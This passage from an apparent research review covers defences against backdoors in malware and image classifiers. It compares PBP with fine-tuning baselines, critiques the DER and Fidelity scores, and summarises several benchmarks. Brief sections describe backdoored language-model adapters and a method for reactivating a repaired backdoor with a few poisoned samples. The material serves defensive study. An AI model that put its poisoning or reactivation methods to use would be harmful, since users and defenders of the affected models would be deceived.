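Nguyen and colleagues compared PBP with five kinds of fine-tuning, giving each a clean set equal to 10% of the training data. One updates the whole network and another updates only its final layer. Two others reset the final layer to random weights, after which one trains the whole network and the other trains everything except that layer. The fifth, feature shift tuning (FST), pushes the final layer's weights away from their original values. The comparison again used the explanation-guided attack on EMBER and Jigsaw Puzzle on AndroZoo.

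| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR before repair | Lowest ASR among the five baselines | ASR after PBP | Clean accuracy before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.23% | 99.27% | 17.83% | 99.01%, 96.57% |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.79% | 99.16% | 15.44% | 98.94%, 96.52% |
| EMBER | 2% | 99.43% | 99.52% | 17.83% | 98.98%, 96.57% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.43% | 99.76% | 17.58% | 98.99%, 96.41% |
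| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.91% | 70.38% | 3.83% | 98.53%, 96.76% |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.90% | 97.07% | 13.26% | 98.56%, 96.88% |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 99.45% | 0.01% | 4.73% | 98.58%, 96.64% |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.72% | 1.90% | 0.89% | 98.59%, 96.86% |

(PBP's figures for EMBER at 0.5% and 2% are identical, which may be a copying slip.)

According to the paper's abstract, PBP reduces the attack success rate from 100% to "almost 0%" with only 1% of the training data. This is a fair description of the AndroZoo results, where a clean set of 983 apps brought the rate down to between 0.73% and 4.00%. On EMBER, however, the lowest rate in the main comparison was 15.44%, even with a clean set ten times as large relative to the training data. That is still a large improvement, since all five baselines left the rate slightly higher than before and the same trigger gets about 70% of malware past an unpoisoned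 model.

On AndroZoo, the baselines did better than in the slides, which list their attack success rates as above 90%. At a poisoning rate of 2%, FST reduced the attack success rate to 0.01% and kept clean accuracy at 98.55%, beating PBP on both measures. But FST barely helped at rates of 0.5% and 1%. Since a defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, PBP has the advantage of working to some degree in every row of the results table.

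Nguyen and colleagues also tested PBP on CIFAR-10, with BadNets, SIG and Blended attacks at four poisoning rates. They compared it only with FST, a method designed for images. On a ResNet-18 network, FST left the lower attack success rate in eight of the 12 tests. On VGG19-BN, PBP did better in eight of 12, including every test with SIG or Blended. PBP's highest attack success rate across both networks was 10.32%, compared with 29.10% for FST. The two methods lost similar amounts of clean accuracy, often two to five percentage points. PBP therefore seems competitive on images, but there is no general reason to prefer it to a method designed for them.

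### What the clean examples must contain

PBP depends on the clean set's contents as well as its size. In one experiment on AndroZoo, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of malware families in the clean set. With about 30 families, PBP reduced the attack success rate from 99.72% to 0.62%. With about three, the rate stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy still fell from 98.59% to 91.95%. They did not test any number in between.

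This failure would be hard for a defender to notice. Without the trigger, the defender could see only a drop in clean accuracy, which also happens when the repair works. The defender can at least check the number of families beforehand if the malware has family labels, but EMBER, as the experimenters used it, has none.

The ratio of malicious to harmless samples in the clean set also affects the repair. On AndroZoo, PBP left an attack success rate of 49.15% when the set had one malicious app for every hundred harmless ones, but 0.14% when it had four. On EMBER, with one malicious file for every ten harmless ones, the attack success rate was 35.02% and clean accuracy was only 83.21%.

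Nguyen and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on part of the original training data, which gave results as good or slightly better in most of their tests. This is risky if nobody knows which samples are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random 10% of EMBER's labelled training files would include about 600 poisoned ones. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning data is clean and leave the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data to future work.

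In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues argue that the assumption that a defender has clean data suits images better than security data, because only experts can confirm that a program or a network connection is harmless. They tried an existing repair, Selective Amnesia, on a neural network that detects infected computers from their network traffic. The method fine-tunes a model on random labels to erase both the learned task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not eliminate the attack completely.

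Their own method needs no trusted data, but it does need the training set and the means to retrain, so it suits a firm that trains in-house. It assumes that the attacker changed only samples labelled harmless and that the trigger uses features that matter to the classifier. It first reduces the data to a few important features (16 for EMBER) and groups the harmless samples into clusters. The largest cluster and all the malicious samples form a starting set, which the method treats as clean. It trains a model on this set, measures the model's loss on every other cluster, adds the clusters with the lowest loss, and repeats. Poisoned clusters should have a high loss and so stay out of the set until the end.

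Once 80% of the clusters have been accepted, the defender either discards the rest or "patches" them by overwriting their important features with values taken at random from the trusted samples. This should destroy the trigger but keep the other information. For an ordinary trigger in network traffic, discarding left attack success rates of 0% to 6.45%, with false-positive rates of 0.02% to 0.21% on harmless traffic. With a model made of decision trees, patching left attack success rates of up to 11% but kept the false-positive rate at or below 0.08%.

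More poisoned samples passed the filter when the trigger was built to resemble normal traffic. That trigger also worked on the neural network without any poisoning, a case Severi and colleagues place outside the scope of their defence.

### Two scores for one repair

A repair changes at least two numbers, and researchers often combine them into one. Nguyen and colleagues use the Defence Effectiveness Rating (DER):

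DER = [ max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ] / 2

The score runs from 0 to 1. The TrojAI programme used a different measure for its mitigation rounds, which Reese and colleagues call Fidelity:

Fidelity = (fall in ASR / ASR before) × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before)

Take the EMBER model with a poisoning rate of 5%. PBP reduced its attack success rate from 99.43% to 17.58%, a fall of 0.8185, and its clean accuracy from 98.99% to 96.41%, a fall of 0.0258. This gives

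DER = (0.8185 − 0.0258 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.90

Fidelity = (0.8185 / 0.9943) × (0.9641 / 0.9899) ≈ 0.82 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

The two scores differ for the same repair mainly because a repair that changes nothing has a Fidelity of 0 but a DER of 0.5. The failed repair with three malware families has a DER of about 0.47, which looks like partial success to a reader who doesn't know the formula.

Some hypothetical outcomes for the same EMBER model show what the scores reward.

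| Outcome | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBP's actual result | 96.41% | 17.58% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| No change | 98.99% | 99.43% | 0.50 | 0 |
| The model calls every file malicious | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| The model behaves as if no one had poisoned it | 98.99% | 70.19% | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Both scores give full credit for an attack success rate of zero, however the model achieves it. The explanation-guided trigger also works on clean models, so the attack success rate stays above zero even after the defender has removed every effect of the poisoning. A fully repaired classifier therefore scores worse than a useless one that blocks everything. To interpret either score, a reader needs to see the attack success rate on a clean model beside it.

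### False alarms and unbalanced data

Clean accuracy counts a missed piece of malware and a blocked harmless file as the same kind of mistake. Nguyen and colleagues say that PBP loses accuracy because the repaired model calls some harmless files malicious, but they do not report how many. The EMBER test set has 200,000 files, so a fall in accuracy of 2.58 percentage points means 5,160 extra mistakes. If these are all harmless files, and half the test set is harmless, the false-positive rate rises by 5,160 / 100,000, or about five percentage points.

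Before the repair, the false-alarm rate was under 1%, judging by the precision and recall that Nguyen and colleagues report for a nearly identical model. So a seemingly minor drop in accuracy could mean about seven times as many false alarms, yet it lowers the DER by only 0.013.

Accuracy is even harder to interpret on AndroZoo, where a program that called every app harmless would score 90.1%. With the smallest clean set and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the model repaired by PBP had a clean accuracy of 91.29%. It is clearly not calling every app harmless, since it misses only 2.90% of triggered malware. Its mistakes are probably harmless apps flagged as malware.

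Suppose the repaired model still catches 89% of ordinary malware. Out of 1,000 apps, about 99 are malicious, and the model catches 88 and misses 11. An accuracy of 91.29% means 87 mistakes, so the other 76 must be false alarms. Nearly half of the model's warnings would be wrong, compared with about one in 13 before the repair. The F1 score would fall from 0.91 to about 0.67, while clean accuracy falls by only seven points. Yet this repair has a DER of 0.86 and a Fidelity of 0.89, and it scores better on Fidelity than the EMBER repair.

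Some baselines did worse than the trivial program. With the same small clean set and a poisoning rate of 2%, the method that resets and freezes the final layer reduced the attack success rate to 1.84%, but the repaired model's clean accuracy was 83.12%.

Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues took the AndroZoo models they had repaired with the larger clean set and trained them on that set in the ordinary way for 20 more rounds. Clean accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The attack success rate rose from 3.83% to 5.73% at the lowest poisoning rate and fell at the other three.

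When a model has more than two possible outputs, a repair can lower the attack success rate without restoring correct behaviour. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes backdoors in world models, networks that predict the results of actions so that a planner can choose among them. After repair, the planner took the attacker's preferred action less often, but with the trigger present it still completed its task at most 10% of the time, compared with 67% to 82% without the trigger (leaving out one repair that ruined the model). Clean models kept most of their performance under the same trigger, so the remaining failures came from the backdoor. This is largely not a problem for malware classifiers, because a malicious file that isn't labelled "harmless" gets the correct label.

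### Relearning a removed backdoor

A low attack success rate straight after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested several repairs for image classifiers by trying to bring the backdoor back. One of these repairs was FST, which four of the same researchers had designed.

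Each repaired model was retrained for five rounds on 1,000 pictures. A few of these carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They numbered less than 1% of the poisoned pictures used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Every ordinary repair failed this test, with the attack success rate recovering by about 82% on average for a pruning method and 85% for FST. Clean models given the same training did not pick up the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept some of it.

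One repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, lasted through retraining. They fine-tuned backdoored models on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.09% to 1.34%, and retraining raised it only to 2.22%. A buyer couldn't normally do this because it requires the trigger, but the experiment shows that a repair can last.

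To see why the other repairs didn't, Min and colleagues blended the parameters of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

W = (1 − t) W_backdoored + t W_repaired

When the repaired and backdoored models were mixed about equally, the attack success rate was already above 20% for ordinary repairs. After exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had evidently stopped as soon as the backdoor no longer showed, when the parameters were still close to those of the backdoored model.

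Their own repair, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to move the model further from the backdoored one. At each training step it shifts the parameters a little towards the backdoored model, calculates the update there and applies it to the actual parameters. It trains on clean pictures and on pictures with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after retraining. PAM was less reliable on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, where one attack's success rate recovered to 14.26% and clean accuracy fell by almost five points on average. PAM also needs a good reconstruction of the trigger, and Neural Cleanse's attempts on malware classifiers mostly identified the wrong features.

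An attacker able to retrain a repaired model could simply plant a new backdoor, so Min and colleagues designed an attack that leaves the repaired model unchanged. The attacker retrains a copy, then trains a second network to make small changes to triggered pictures so that the repaired model responds to them as the retrained copy would. The first version also fooled clean models, which means it was partly exploiting natural weaknesses. Min and colleagues therefore added a penalty for fooling a model that had undergone exact purification. With this penalty, the attack raised the success rate by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. When the attacker had prepared it for a repair method other than the one used, the success rate averaged 32.1%.

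The objection also leaves out firms that keep updating their models. A security firm might repair its classifier and then go on training it with files from open platforms. If a handful of poisoned files can restore the old backdoor, the attacker's second attempt takes much less work than the first. Nguyen and colleagues did not test PBP for this, since their extra rounds of training used only clean apps.

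Later work finds the same pattern in other kinds of model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines adapters, small sets of added weights that change how a language model behaves. One repaired adapter's attack success rate rose from 0% to 100% after a single round of training on five poisoned samples. The same training left an unpoisoned model and a cleanly trained adapter at 0%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) studies models that handle both pictures and text. It reports that existing repairs failed after as few as 50 poisoned samples, while its own method resisted for longer.

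*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) considers an attacker who can't retrain the model but can query it without limit and adapt the trigger to the repair. The paper's pruning method kept this attack's success rate below 50% in half of the tests on German traffic signs. A competing method, SAU, kept more of the altered signs out of the attacker's class but labelled barely more of them correctly.

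Only exact purification lasted reliably, so it matters whether a defender can learn the real trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of the training samples, producing a model that recognises triggered inputs with an error of at most ε. The paper proves that a defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and get a recogniser that is just as good. Such an attacker therefore can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

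The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, and getting them may be the hardest part. It covers dirty-label backdoors, but not attacks in which the attacker designs the poisoned inputs and leaves their labels correct, as malware attackers usually do. Kaneko's experiments are on language models.

### Removal without detection

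In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Two of them had helped to prove that some backdoors are undetectable. They compare this kind of removal to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The technique comes from research on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

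P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three calls are correct. Each call looks random, whatever x and y are. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

To apply this to classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues count a backdoor as removed only if the repaired model is essentially the same as one drawn from a "canonical" set of clean models, which the defender defines without reference to the suspect model. This is a much stricter test than a low attack success rate. If the repaired model doesn't depend on the suspect one, it can't contain a remnant for an attacker to reactivate.

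The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the true relationship between inputs and labels to have a known mathematical form, which the defender usually has to assume. The attacker may have complete control of the model but cannot change that relationship.

For labels that are close to a linear function of the input, the repair works on one input at a time. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the suspect model on them, and estimates the input's label by fitting a straight line to the two predictions. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The points usually lie far from the input, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the model around a chosen input.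 By contrast, averaging predictions over slightly noisy copies of an input fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood.

This repair needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch needs a number at least proportional to n, the number of features. In the basic version, however, the guarantee allows an error up to 20n times that of the suspect model. With EMBER's 2,351 features, the factor is about 47,000. The suspect model would have to be accurate to about 0.000002 on most inputs to guarantee that the repaired predictions are within 0.1 of the canonical value.

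Another of their results covers yes-or-no features, like those used for Android malware, and includes shallow decision trees. It assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, so an average input has half its features switched on, whereas an average app in Yang and colleagues' dataset has about 50 of 10,000 switched on. Goldwasser and colleagues present their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models. A version for malware would need a rule for working out one file's label from a model's predictions for other, random files, and it is hard to see what that rule would be.

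## What benchmarks show when image defences meet the same conditions

Researchers who invent a defence usually also design its test, choosing the pictures, the network, the attacks and the rival defences. Two papers that both report an attack success rate of 3% may therefore have used tests of very different difficulty. A benchmark puts many defences through the same tests, which makes their scores comparable.

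### What a benchmark has to hold fixed

The choice of dataset affects a defence's results because a repaired model has more ways to be wrong with 200 classes than with ten. The choice of model also matters because several pruning methods, such as PBP, use statistics stored in batch normalisation layers and can't work on a network without such layers.

To compare defences against the same attack, experimenters need to keep both the poisoned pictures and the poisoning rate the same. Most choose at random which pictures to poison, and *BackdoorBench* notes that the attack success rate often varies a lot when someone repeats the same attack. The choice of pictures made more difference at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%. The rate matters too, since some defences work well only when it is high.

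Differences in the defender's resources are easier to overlook. A repair method given 2,500 clean images has an advantage over one given 20. Most defences also have settings, such as how many neurons to prune, that can lower the attack success rate but reduce clean accuracy. If researchers tune their own method carefully and run competing methods with default settings, their own will probably score better even if it is the weaker method.

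### BackdoorBench

The 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Its main comparison tests 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences at five poisoning rates, using four networks and four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), German traffic signs (43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). That would make 15,360 combinations, of which the paper reports 11,492. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack can't poison 5% of CIFAR-100, because the target class is only 1% of the data.

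For each pairing, the team measured clean accuracy, the attack success rate and the share of triggered pictures given the correct label. The last two can add up to less than 100%, because a repaired model may give a triggered picture a label that is neither the attacker's nor the correct one. This shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes.

At a poisoning rate of 5% on one standard network, most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of clean accuracy. BadNets was the easiest attack to remove. Blended, which is just as old, resisted most defences on all four datasets, so BadNets alone is an easy test of a defence. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

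More poison did not always make a backdoor harder to remove. Defences that filter the training data mostly did worse as the poisoning rate rose, because they missed more poisoned pictures. But with plain fine-tuning and three related repairs, the attack success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. ABL is an extreme case. This defence sets aside the training samples whose loss suggests poison and later makes the model unlearn them. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 pictures ABL set aside was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%.

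*BackdoorBench* concludes that heavy poisoning makes the difference between clean and poisoned samples more visible. That is probably right in general, but in this clean-label example, a 10% poisoning rate puts the trigger on every picture of the target class, because each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. The network is never trained on that class without the trigger. Before any repair, the model's accuracy on clean pictures was 92%, compared with 99% at the lower rate, which is roughly what one would expect if it had learned nine classes and mostly failed to recognise the tenth. An attacker who needs the model to pass an accuracy check would not choose that rate.

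The team also varied one important setting of each defence. Pruning methods were very sensitive to their settings, while results for ABL and I-BAU, which trains a model to resist a reconstructed trigger, changed little.

### Sixteen repairs with little clean data

Dunnett and colleagues added five more methods to the BackdoorBench code and measured how well repairs work when the defender has very few clean pictures. They tested 16 repairs against eight attacks on three datasets and four networks, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Each repair received two, ten or 100 clean pictures per class, and they repeated every test with ten different random selections of pictures, for a total of 122,236 runs.

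As well as the attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy, they measured how far a repair falls short of restoring the right answers:

shortfall = (clean accuracy before repair − accuracy on triggered pictures after repair) / clean accuracy before repair

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 90%, and a repair reduces the attack success rate to zero, but the repaired model labels only 60% of triggered pictures correctly. The shortfall is (90 − 60)/90, or about 0.33. The attacker can no longer control the label, but the model still mislabels four in ten of these pictures.

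Dunnett and colleagues compared newer defences with two simple methods from 2018, plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning. None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median results. Two of them, AWN and RNP, were meant to improve on another method, ANP, but performed worse than it. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU lowered the median attack success rate and restored more correct labels than plain fine-tuning, but both lost more clean accuracy. Overall, the study found the progress since 2018 "less substantial than claimed in most works".

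When clean data was scarce, fine-tuning methods lost the most, mainly in clean accuracy. With two images per class, a defender has only 20 images to repair a CIFAR-10 model, and a large network can easily fit those 20 while losing much of what it had learned. Pruning methods lost less, presumably because they change less of the model.

Some of these results seem to contradict *BackdoorBench*, where BadNets was easy to remove. In the tests by Dunnett and colleagues, most repairs had very uneven results against it. The amount of clean data probably explains much of the difference. The fine-tuning defences in *BackdoorBench* received 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, which is two and a half times the most that Dunnett and colleagues provided. Dunnett and colleagues also found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most repairs. But they compared the spread of results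 over all attacks, networks and datasets together, which would hide an effect that ran in opposite directions for different attacks. They also tested no rate below 1%.

In both studies, the Blended attack was hard to remove and results got worse on more complex images. How good a defence looks can depend heavily on the test. I-BAU did relatively well at all five poisoning rates in the BackdoorBench runs on CIFAR-10, but worse than plain fine-tuning on every measure used by Dunnett and colleagues.

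### What 183 papers tested

In November 2025 Abad and colleagues published a criticism of how researchers test backdoor defences. They read 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security, and recorded how each defence was tested.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on the small images of CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. The claim in the paper's conclusion is much stronger, that 73% were tested only on these two datasets. ImageNet-1K, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appears in about 20% of the papers. A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks, most often BadNets and Blended. None of the five most popular attacks is newer than 2021.

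About 58% of the surveyed papers consider an adaptive attacker, with 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Yet in the survey's introduction, Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence. Both can be true only if many of the 58% treat such attackers superficially. The survey records whether a paper considered an adaptive attacker, so even a half-hearted attempt to break one's own defence would count.

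Only about 5% of the papers report running time, which an operator needs to know before installing a defence. Most don't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor. About 80% provide source code, which made a large comparison possible.

### The same defences on harder pictures

Abad and colleagues then ran the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which is a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They tested five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus) at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned models.

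The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in its abstract and 15 elsewhere. Its list has 15 rows, but one row contains two names, I-BAU and BAN, so 16 seems right. Three of the defences only check whether a model has a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues tested those separately.

The table gives average results for six of the other 13 defences. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses it to retrain the original. Metasift tries to find a clean subset of the training data. PDB and Trap and Replace change the training procedure, and Spectral Signatures and Incompatibility Clustering look for poisoned samples. The accuracy without a defence is the mean over the four networks, and the attack success rates are for a poisoning rate of 5%.

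| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy, no poison | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy, 5% poison | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy, no poison | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy, 5% poison | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | – | 69.4% | – | – |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% | No result | No result | No result |
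| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 55.0% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 69.2% | 66.7% | 80.0% | No result | No result | No result |

A defence that works well on one dataset can fail on another. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where it kept full accuracy and stopped nearly every attack. On CIFAR-100, it cut clean accuracy to about 12%, too low for the model to be useful, and the attack still worked on almost half of the triggered images. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

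Abad and colleagues don't explain why Metasift fails on the easier dataset. With its default settings, it may keep too few of the 500 training pictures in each CIFAR-100 class to train a good model. If so, the failure may be easy to correct.

NAD's attack success rate on ImageNet-1K was 50% both with and without poison, so it may not reflect a backdoor. A ruined network may give every image the same label, which makes the success rate 100% if that label is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. The 50% average could therefore mean that half of the ruined models labelled every image as the target class.

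The same problem affects a score that Abad and colleagues propose for how consistently a defence performs on different datasets:

MADS = (1 / (E × D)) Σₑ Σᵢ | ASRₑᵢ − mean ASRₑ |

Here E is the number of experiments, D the number of datasets, ASRₑᵢ the attack success rate in experiment e on dataset i, and mean ASRₑ its average over the datasets. A low score means that the attack success rate hardly changes from one dataset to another. The score does not include accuracy, so a defence can score well by making every model useless. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB all scored near zero, but on ImageNet-1K Trap and Replace left a clean accuracy of about 14%, I-BAU left about 2%, and PDB produced no results.

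The results also depended on the kind of trigger. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, the clean-label attack, was much harder to stop. The defences that suppressed it best reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the most usable compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. With Incompatibility Clustering, even BadNets, which uses a simple trigger, succeeded 93.8% of the time.

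These averages mix strong attacks with weak ones. Without any defence, Blended and WaNet succeeded only 34% to 51% of the time on the three convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, so a defence that leaves a 40% success rate against them may have done nothing. WaNet also reduced one network's clean accuracy from 72.4% to 51.7%, and a buyer who tested the model on held-out images would have rejected it. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor and Narcissus almost never worked, so Metasift's good result there reflects only its performance against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. It does not show how the method would handle an effective clean-label attack on large photographs.

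Abad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three model detectors, Neural Cleanse and the newer Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models per test. The detectors often identified models with BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors, but missed those with Narcissus backdoors when the attack worked. With ten models, each miss lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points, and a test on poisoned models alone can't measure the false-positive rate.

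Abad and colleagues urge researchers to include adaptive attackers, but their own experiments use published attacks without adapting them to each defence. In this respect, their results are more likely to overstate the defences' effectiveness than to understate it.

### Damage to clean models, repeated runs and time limits

Most models that somebody checks or repairs will presumably have no backdoor, so the damage a defence does to clean models matters. On CIFAR-100, 11 of the 13 defences reduced the accuracy of unpoisoned models by at least eight percentage points, and one of them, AIBD, reduced it to 3.6%. The exceptions were ABL, which did not reduce accuracy, and BaDExpert, a run-time check.

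BaDExpert's clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models was 82.4%, higher than with no defence, yet its attack success rate with 5% poison was 87.9%. Both numbers make sense if they cover only the pictures that the check lets through. Abad and colleagues hint at this when they write that backdoors stay active on the samples that filters don't remove. In that case, the 87.9% leaves out the triggered pictures that BaDExpert blocked, even though blocking them is the purpose of a run-time check, and it isn't comparable with the attack success rate of a repaired model.

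A defence that barely affects the accuracy of clean models can still greatly reduce that of poisoned ones. With ABL, unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models had an accuracy of 69.7%, about the same as with no defence. At every poisoning rate from 0.5% upwards, accuracy with ABL was 0.2% or less.

To see how much results vary between runs, Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A paper that reports one run per test could therefore easily present a lucky result as an improvement. A defender would also find the variation hard to notice, because clean accuracy, which they can measure, usually stays stable.

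Incompatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within the ten-hour time limit, and none of them has a result for ImageNet-1K. Other runs on that dataset failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The averages leave out failed runs, so two defences in the same column may be averaged over different tests. Abad and colleagues count 2,798 successful runs, excluding those of Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. The counted runs took over 170 days of computing, and with the preparatory work the study used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

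Few research groups could repeat this for every new defence. Abad and colleagues therefore propose a public list of baseline results that researchers can quote in later papers instead of rerunning the experiments. The *BackdoorBench* website already offers something similar. It has a leaderboard of all its pairings and lets users download the backdoored models, but it covers only the conditions its team chose.

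### Are default settings fair?

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the settings in its published code, which may suit other images and networks better. Someone who used CIFAR-10 settings for a defence on ImageNet-1K and saw accuracy drop to 0.1% would adjust them. The benchmark may therefore have measured how well default settings transfer, making methods that need adjusting look worse than they are.

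Abad and colleagues concede that using default or published settings "probably did" lead them to underestimate several defences, but they consider this choice the only fair and realistic one. Most of the original papers report settings found by experiment and give no rule for choosing them in a new situation. Dunnett and colleagues, who also relied on such settings, add that a defender can't see the attack success rate and so can adjust the settings only to protect clean accuracy. Holding back clean pictures to check that accuracy leaves fewer for the repair.

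Results at default settings are a fairer estimate of what a defender would get for some failures than for others. With Incompatibility Clustering on CIFAR-100, the model kept an accuracy of 66.7%, but 80% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. A defender would have seen a modest loss of accuracy and no reason to change anything, so the default result is a fair estimate. By contrast, any defender would notice that Metasift had reduced accuracy to 12% on CIFAR-100, or that NAD had reduced it to 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, and would try other settings or another method. These failures show that the defaults don't transfer, but not that the methods can't work.

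A fairer protocol would tune each defence on clean accuracy alone, with the same amount of computing and the same clean pictures for all. The guidelines from Abad and colleagues partly cover this by recommending that a comparison use default settings for all methods or give all of them the same tuning effort. Neither large study has tried tuning on clean accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the ruined models it would save. Settings that protect accuracy may also leave the backdoor in place. In the *BackdoorBench* tests of NAD, strong distillation greatly reduced accuracy, while weak distillation did not remove the Blended backdoor.

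### No common test for malware defences

No shared benchmark of backdoor defences for malware classifiers appears to have been published by late 2026. The survey by Abad and colleagues includes at least one malware defence, PBP, but their experiments use only images. Utomo and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still had to assemble their own combination of data, triggers and filters.

Tools that cover several kinds of data leave software out. *Backdoor Pony* (Mercier, Smolin and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that lets users pick a dataset, model, attack and defence from menus and see the results as charts. It handles pictures, text, sound and graphs (networks of linked items, such as molecules or social contacts). It has six attacks and five defences in total, so there are very few for each kind of data and no defences for graphs. Mercier and colleagues left out the Blended attack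 because they thought it performed very similarly to BadNets. The two may perform similarly before a defence acts, but both large benchmarks of repairs found Blended among the hardest attacks to remove.

Users can add new attacks, defences and datasets to Backdoor Pony within these four kinds of data. Supporting Windows programs would take more than a new dataset, because the tool would have to add a trigger without breaking the program and then check that the program still runs. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) covered the same four kinds of data in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* and mentioned malware detection only as a possible target. They compared attacks, not defences, and found that larger triggers usually worked better.

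Malware researchers share data. According to *EMBER2024* (2025), the original EMBER dataset was meant to stimulate research on malware detection, as benchmark datasets had done for computer vision, and was also intended for research on attacks and defences. But EMBER standardises only the data, so each research group still chooses the classifier, the attack, the poisoning rate, the defender's clean data and the amount of tuning.

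*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), a newer collection, has a similar limit. It provides altered malware files and the scores that several detectors gave them, which could help someone who studies evasion, but it contains no standard set of backdoored classifiers on which to compare defences. The files were chosen mainly for how well they evade the 2018 EMBER classifier, which the paper describes as much easier to fool than modern classifiers and commercial antivirus products. They were not checked to see whether they still work.

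The malware defences described earlier show what is missing:

| Defence | Test data | Attack | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging rare feature values, from Tian and colleagues | EMBER and Android apps from 2017 to 2020 | Their own sparse-feature attack | The training data, before training |
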